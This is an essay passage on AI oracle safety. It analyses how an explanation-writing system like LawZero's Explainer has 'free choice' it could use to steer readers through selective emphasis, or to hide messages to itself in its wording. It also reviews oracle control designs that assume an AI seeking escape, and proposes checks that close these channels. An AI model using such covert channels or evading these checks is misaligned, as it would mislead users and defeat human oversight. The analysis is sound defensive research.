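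A language model's explanation of the Predictor's answers might well be wrong. Language models can guess each other's reasons because they learn from much the same text and probably assess patients in similar ways. But the Predictor would be most valuable where it had learned something that no language model had, and a language model's guess would be least reliable there. These explanations also describe why a model gave an answer, not why people get heart disease. If the model is wrong about the disease, an accurate explanation of its reasons will repeat the mistake.

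### Proofs that people can check but not yet understand

In mathematics, people can be certain that a result is true without knowing why. A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that came out of work with the company's AI, Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

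At five seconds a line, a person reading eight hours every day would need about eight years to finish the earlier version. A 76,000-line version, which would take about two weeks to read, followed on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that it also passed the computer checks. The shorter version gives mathematicians a realistic chance of finding the ideas in the proof, though it doesn't make the result any more certain. Even someone who takes part in the work may not be able to follow all of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

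Another result from 2026, on the Jacobian conjecture, is easy to check for a different reason. The conjecture is about maps that move points using polynomials. For example, one such map sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). It stretches some directions and squeezes others, but its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map scales small areas, is 1 everywhere. A second polynomial map undoes it by sending (u, v) back to (u − v², v). The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map.

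A counterexample that came from work with the AI model Fable shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, one can calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Anyone who does the calculation knows that the conjecture is false, but the formula alone doesn't show how someone could have thought of it, so Tao still had something to work out.

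The Predictor would give mathematicians less than either of these results. For the Riemann hypothesis, it could at most return its highest possible answer, about 0.996, which would hardly change the mind of anyone who already believed the hypothesis. However, if the Predictor somehow contained a proof, a user could try to extract it character by character through yes-or-no questions. At 40 characters a line and seven questions a character, the 76,000-line version would take about 21 million questions, or about a week at 33 questions a second.

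Errors in a proof would matter much less than errors in a scientific theory, because Lean would reject a faulty step and the user could try again. A mathematician could get a result they could be certain of through a narrow and somewhat unreliable interface, and look for the ideas behind it afterwards. A biologist who spelled out a theory of the drug in the same way would still need experiments to find out whether it was true, because no program could confirm it.

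## How explanations give the machine room to choose

A biologist can usually learn more from an explanation than from a number, but an explanation also lets the system that writes it choose among many true versions. When designers release explanations, the amount of safety they give up depends on how much choice the system has, which is not the same as how long the explanations are.

### Channel width and free choice

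Suppose a user asks the Predictor a thousand questions. At eight bits each, the answers can carry up to 8,000 bits, enough for a thousand characters of plain text. But if the prior and the data determine every answer, the system has no room to choose any of those bits, because changing an answer would introduce an error.

Suppose a system writes 20 true sentences about how the drug works, and each has about 1,000 acceptable wordings. There are then about 1,000^20, or 10^60, acceptable versions. The system's free choice among them is the base-2 logarithm of this number, or about 200 bits, even though every version is true.

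Besides choosing the wording, the machine can also choose which facts to include and how to order them. If 60 true statements about the drug are relevant and the explanation has room for 20, there are about 4.2 × 10^15 ways to select them, which adds 52 bits of choice. The 20 statements can come in any order, which adds another 61 bits.

| Output | Channel width | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 8 bits | 0 |
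| One probability, given an impossible context | 8 bits | almost 8 bits |
| A thousand probabilities | 8,000 bits | 0 |
| 20 true sentences of 100 characters each | 16,000 bits | about 312 bits |

Free choice can't exceed channel width, so a narrow channel is one way to limit it. But a wide channel need not contain any.

Neither number measures danger directly. A forecast about a bank run may have only two self-consistent values, which is one bit of free choice, but that bit could determine whether the bank fails. Most of the 10^60 versions of the explanation differ in ways that don't matter to anyone. A system without any aims would also have all 312 bits, and habits from its training would determine them. Free choice is therefore an upper limit on how far a hidden aim could shape a truthful output. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues describe the capacity to hold a goal as a capacity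 for arbitrary choice.

### What the freedom allows

The simplest way for the machine to use this freedom is to choose which facts to emphasize. In some patients, a second compound keeps the protein inactive. Of these patients, 20% recover without the drug, and the Predictor's estimate with the drug is 41%. "The drug roughly doubles the chance of recovery" and "Most of these patients will stay ill even with the drug" are both fair summaries. A doctor who reads only the first will probably prescribe the drug more often than one who reads only the second.

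The tone and apparent confidence of an explanation can also make a reader more certain than the evidence justifies, whereas a bare probability such as 0.41 has no tone. If developers reward explanations that readers like, the system will gradually learn to choose explanations that win approval, even if nobody intended that. LawZero's rules forbid training the Predictor on the effects of its answers, and the Explainer is supposed to learn which statements make the probabilities more accurate, not which ones please people.

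Finally, a text can have content that its readers don't notice. A choice between two equivalent wordings could carry information to another program, and 200 bits is enough for 25 characters of plain text. This could undo some of the safety that comes from the Predictor having no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 plan that a hidden agent might try to reconstruct a lasting state from the text of its queries. When a user puts earlier results into a query, explanations would have room for a message from the system to itself, but numbers determined by the data would not.

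### Two earlier designs

Researchers worried about AI influencing people through its answers long before LawZero existed. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analysed ways to control an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. It concluded that even this narrow kind of AI presents considerable challenges.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs that should be safe under very pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that the oracle has unlimited intelligence, that it would get its highest possible reward by escaping human control, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

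Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers written by its designers, none of which could lead to an escape. The list might contain only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The oracle earns a reward that depends on how its answer turns out. If it has to say which of five companies' shares will do best next week, it gets 1 for naming the best, 0.75 for the second best and so on down to 0.

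The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful one. Suppose the designers consider any five-bit message safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers people can divide into parts and verify one at a time.

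Someone who rebuilds a theory from thousands of the Predictor's answers combines short messages in this way, often without being able to verify each one. The eight-bit limit does little to protect them. If anything protects them, it is that the system cannot choose its answers.

The counterfactual oracle works more like that. Its answers can be as long as the designers like, but it earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads:

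1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random event decides whether people will see it.
2. Usually they will. The oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.
3. Occasionally the answer stays hidden. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, since it gets a reward only when no one reads its answer. The scoring rule also means it has only one best answer. For example, if the reward is minus the square of the error, the oracle does best on average by giving the expected value.

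Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast. If the forecast is public, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle learns to forecast 6, and the company then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A public forecast would have to be 10.5 to be correct, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The design therefore gives up some accuracy for safety whenever a forecast affects its own outcome, though how a drug works doesn't depend on what anyone predicts about it.

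*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so real users never lose an answer. It also explains that an oracle that aims to give the answer most likely to come true may, if it has a lot of freedom in phrasing, choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true.

Neither design helps much with explanations. A low-bandwidth oracle could pick a theory from a list, but people would have to write the list. A counterfactual oracle needs questions whose answers an automatic system can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that its prediction of whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment in the cases where the answer stays hidden. No measurement gives the correct score for 20 sentences about a mechanism, and if many wordings would get the same score, the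 oracle could still choose between them.

### Leftover choices in graphs and programs

Formal languages remove most of the choice of wording, but other choices remain. For example, a system describing a causal graph with ten variables and 15 arrows can list the arrows in any of 15! orders without changing the theory, which gives it about 40 bits of free choice. If it invented the variables, it can also choose which one to call x1, which one x2 and so on, which adds about 22 bits. The total of 62 bits is about as many as it takes to specify the graph itself.

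Programs give the machine more room to choose. The rule "drug and not blocked" can also be written as "not (blocked or not drug)", and a longer rule can be written in many more ways. Bengio and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell when two programs are equivalent. The constants in a program add further choices. If the patient records establish the recovery rate only to two decimal places, as 0.80, a program that uses 0.8037 will fit them about as well. Each spare digit can carry 3.3 bits, so ten constants with four spare digits each can carry about 133 bits.

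The system may also be able to choose between theories. In the drug example, three graphs fit the records. If a released theory only needs a posterior of at least 0.05, all three qualify, and the system has 1.6 bits of free choice. These few bits matter more than the order of the arrows because they determine what a biologist will believe about the drug.

### Standard forms, short theories and random draws

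Ordinary code can remove many of these choices by putting every theory into a standard form before release. It can sort the arrows, number the invented variables by their place in the graph, and round each constant to the precision the data support. Nobody has to trust the AI for this, because the code runs outside it.

For a rule with only a few true-or-false inputs, a table of every case is a perfect standard form, because all equivalent versions of the rule produce the same table. The rule for the protein has two inputs, so its table has four rows, but a rule with 40 inputs would need about a trillion. For programs in general, no procedure can always determine whether two programs give the same outputs, so some equivalent versions will have different standard forms.

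Designers can also require the shortest theory that predicts the data to within a fixed margin of error. This removes padding and fits the prior that LawZero plans to use. Bengio and colleagues calculate in the 2025 plan that ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. An elaborate hidden agenda would take many more bits, and they expect it to worsen the theory's predictions too. They say this threat needs more research.

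However, the factor of 1,024 applies to only one particular addition. There are 1,024 ways to fill ten meaningless bits, so all the padded versions together start out about as probable as the short theory. The prior also doesn't favour any option when the choice leaves the length unchanged. All 15! orders of the arrows are equally long, so a rule that favours short theories still needs a standard form. The calculation also describes the ideal posterior, which an imperfectly trained network may not match.

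People also can't generally prove that a program is the shortest one that fits. Even if they search for a shorter one and don't find it, it may still exist. And a looser margin of error lets more theories qualify.

The remaining remedy is to draw the theory at random from the posterior. In the drug example, the draw would produce the chain 60% of the time, the by-product graph 30% and both routes 10%. If a random number generator outside the AI makes the draw, nobody can predict the result, and the AI has no free choice in it as long as its probabilities are right.

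If the AI makes the draw itself, checking whether it draws fairly takes a long series of draws, because a single fair draw could produce any of the three graphs. A thousand fair draws should include about 600 chains, give or take about 30, so 700 would be strong evidence of a fault.

A drawback of random draws is that one user in ten would receive a theory with a posterior of only 0.1. With three graphs, releasing them all with their probabilities would be better. But with ten variables, the posterior may be spread over millions of graphs, and a few random draws may be the fairest sample a person can read.

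| Choice | Size in the examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 15 arrows | 40 bits | Sort them |
| Numbering of ten invented variables | up to 22 bits | Number them by their place in the graph |
| 40 spare digits | 133 bits | Round the constants |
| Equivalent forms of a rule | depends on the rule | Use a table if there are few inputs |
| Padding | no fixed limit | Require the shortest adequate theory |
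| Which of three theories to release | 1.6 bits | Draw at random outside the AI, or release all three |

None of these remedies applies to the natural-language labels that people need in order to understand a theory's variables.

### What the Predictor's scores can catch

LawZero has a more general answer to the problem of free choice. Fornasiere and colleagues think it doesn't matter if some of the Explainer's arguments are misleading or self-serving, because the Predictor scores whatever the Explainer proposes.

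This works well against false statements. If the Explainer proposes that the drug has no effect on the protein, the Predictor will give the statement a probability near zero, because the protein was active in exactly the patients who took the drug. Bengio and colleagues argue that it also works against bad reasoning. If an argument looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of its steps will be inconsistent with the probability of the conclusion, and training penalizes this.

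It even works against a biased selection of statements, if all the user wants is the number. In the drug example, the Explainer proposed "the drug acts only through the protein", and the average came to 0.41. Suppose it had proposed "the drug acts at least partly through the protein" instead. That statement has a probability of 0.7, and the chance of recovery with an inactive protein is about 0.243 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. The average comes out the same:

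0.7 × 0.243 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.41

The Explainer can't change the answer by choosing what to mention if the Predictor's probabilities are consistent and there are enough draws. When the probabilities are inconsistent, different statements can lead to different averages, which gives the Explainer some influence over the answer.

But this protects only the number, and the reader also sees which statements the Explainer selected. Suppose each of the 60 true statements about the drug has a probability of 0.99. The Explainer could pick the 20 most favourable or the 20 least favourable, and every statement in either selection would pass. Scoring the statements therefore doesn't reduce the 52 bits of freedom the Explainer has in choosing 20 of the 60.

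The scaffold has to submit another query, about the text's effect on readers, to catch a misleading selection. The query could request the probability that a doctor who reads the text will conclude that most of these patients will recover. If that probability is 0.9 and the Predictor forecasts that 41% will recover, the text is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

LawZero's plans include some of what this would take. The 2025 plan suggests that a second instance of the system could judge whether revealing an answer would cause harm. The 2026 guardrail already weighs the harm of releasing an output, but only when the output is a single number. LawZero also demands auditable criteria for any choice the scaffold makes between coherent outputs, not only between self-consistent forecasts. To cover explanations, designers would have to extend the guardrail to texts and decide which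 false impressions count as harm.

A check of this kind limits how the explanations can affect readers but barely reduces the system's freedom to choose among them. If only one text in a thousand passed, the system would lose about 10 of its 312 bits of free choice. The remaining texts wouldn't mislead doctors in the way the query covers, but they could still differ in ways nobody thought to check.

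Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose the guardrail blocks any release that raises the log-odds of some harm by 0.1 or more, and a hundred explanations each raise them by 0.09. If the effects simply add up, the probability of that harm rises from 0.1% to about 89%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could combine like this, and suggest giving the whole series a risk budget. Releasing only numbers carries the same risk, but a writer with hundreds of bits of free choice has more ways to push readers in the same direction each time.

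On the other hand, people can measure how a text affects its readers, but they can't directly observe that a theory is true. Researchers could show an explanation to a hundred doctors, ask them to predict recovery rates, and compare their answers with the Predictor's forecast of what they would believe. This would test the Predictor on the judgments this check relies on.

Designers could also have the scaffold, rather than the Explainer, select the statements. The scaffold could rank the 60 by how much each would reduce the uncertainty about recovery, then release the top 20 in that order. This would remove the 113 bits of choice the Explainer has in selecting and ordering them. The Explainer would still decide which 60 statements to propose and how to word them. A fixed ranking might also sometimes give a lopsided picture, but the Explainer would have much less control over the direction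 of the bias.

### Theories that users rebuild themselves

A user who rebuilds a theory symbol by symbol also ends up with a text. A page of 20 sentences takes about 8,000 yes-or-no questions, so the answers can carry more information than the page needs. But if the user fixes the questions in advance and the data determine every answer, the system has no free choice over the wording, compared with 312 bits of choice when it writes the page itself. In the ideal case, rebuilding a theory is therefore safer than asking for it, though three conditions have to hold.

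The AI, or another untrusted program, must not pick the questions. A language model that chose each next question could steer the result by asking about some causes and ignoring others. A simple program that always splits the vocabulary in half can't steer it this way. If users choose the questions as they go, they introduce the selective emphasis themselves and may end up with the theory they were hoping for.

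The user must also ask about a text whose author they can trust. If they ask what a scientist will write in a forthcoming article, an honest Predictor will reproduce that scientist's emphasis and attempts to persuade. The Predictor would have no free choice here, but the text could still be manipulative if the scientist is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about language models, which it treats as predictors of text. To trust the reasoning that such a model writes, a reader has to believe that the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner, and the author it predicts might be another AI.

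Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the public shouldn't be able to ask the system about the behavior of agents. This would rule out questions about what a scientist will write. Users could still ask about the shortest correct program in a fixed language, because that program has no author, but they would get code instead of an explanation.

The last condition is that the answers must be close enough to the ideal ones. The zeros in the first table assume they are exact. Suppose nobody would notice an error of up to 0.02 in either direction. An eight-bit answer could then take about ten values, which is 3.3 bits of free choice. A thousand such answers would allow about 3,300 bits of free choice, ten times as many as the written explanation.

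Yes-or-no questions greatly reduce the machine's room to choose, because an answer of 0.97 means "yes" even if it is off by 0.02. Only close calls leave any choice, but they are common in ordinary prose. If a sentence has 1,000 equally likely wordings, the user will meet about ten points where both halves of the vocabulary are equally likely. If the user always takes the likelier half, a tiny error decides each time, so over 20 sentences the machine can again choose 200 bits of the wording.

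The user can get rid of nearly all of them by drawing each half at random with the probability that the Predictor gives it, using a random number generator outside the AI. A network that could move this probability anywhere between 0.48 and 0.52 would have very little influence on the draw:

1 − H(0.48) ≈ 0.001 bits

Over 200 close calls, that comes to about a quarter of a bit. The user also has to treat answers near 0 or 1 as certain, or small errors in the other 7,800 answers would add up. A formal language with a standard form has fewer close calls because it has only one correct way to write each theory.

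Errors also have to be coordinated to cause this kind of harm. If they were independent, any particular pattern of 200 choices would come up about once in 10^60 attempts. LawZero's safety argument relies on the same idea. But the margin of 0.02 is an assumption, and Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how far a trained Predictor would be from the ideal answers.
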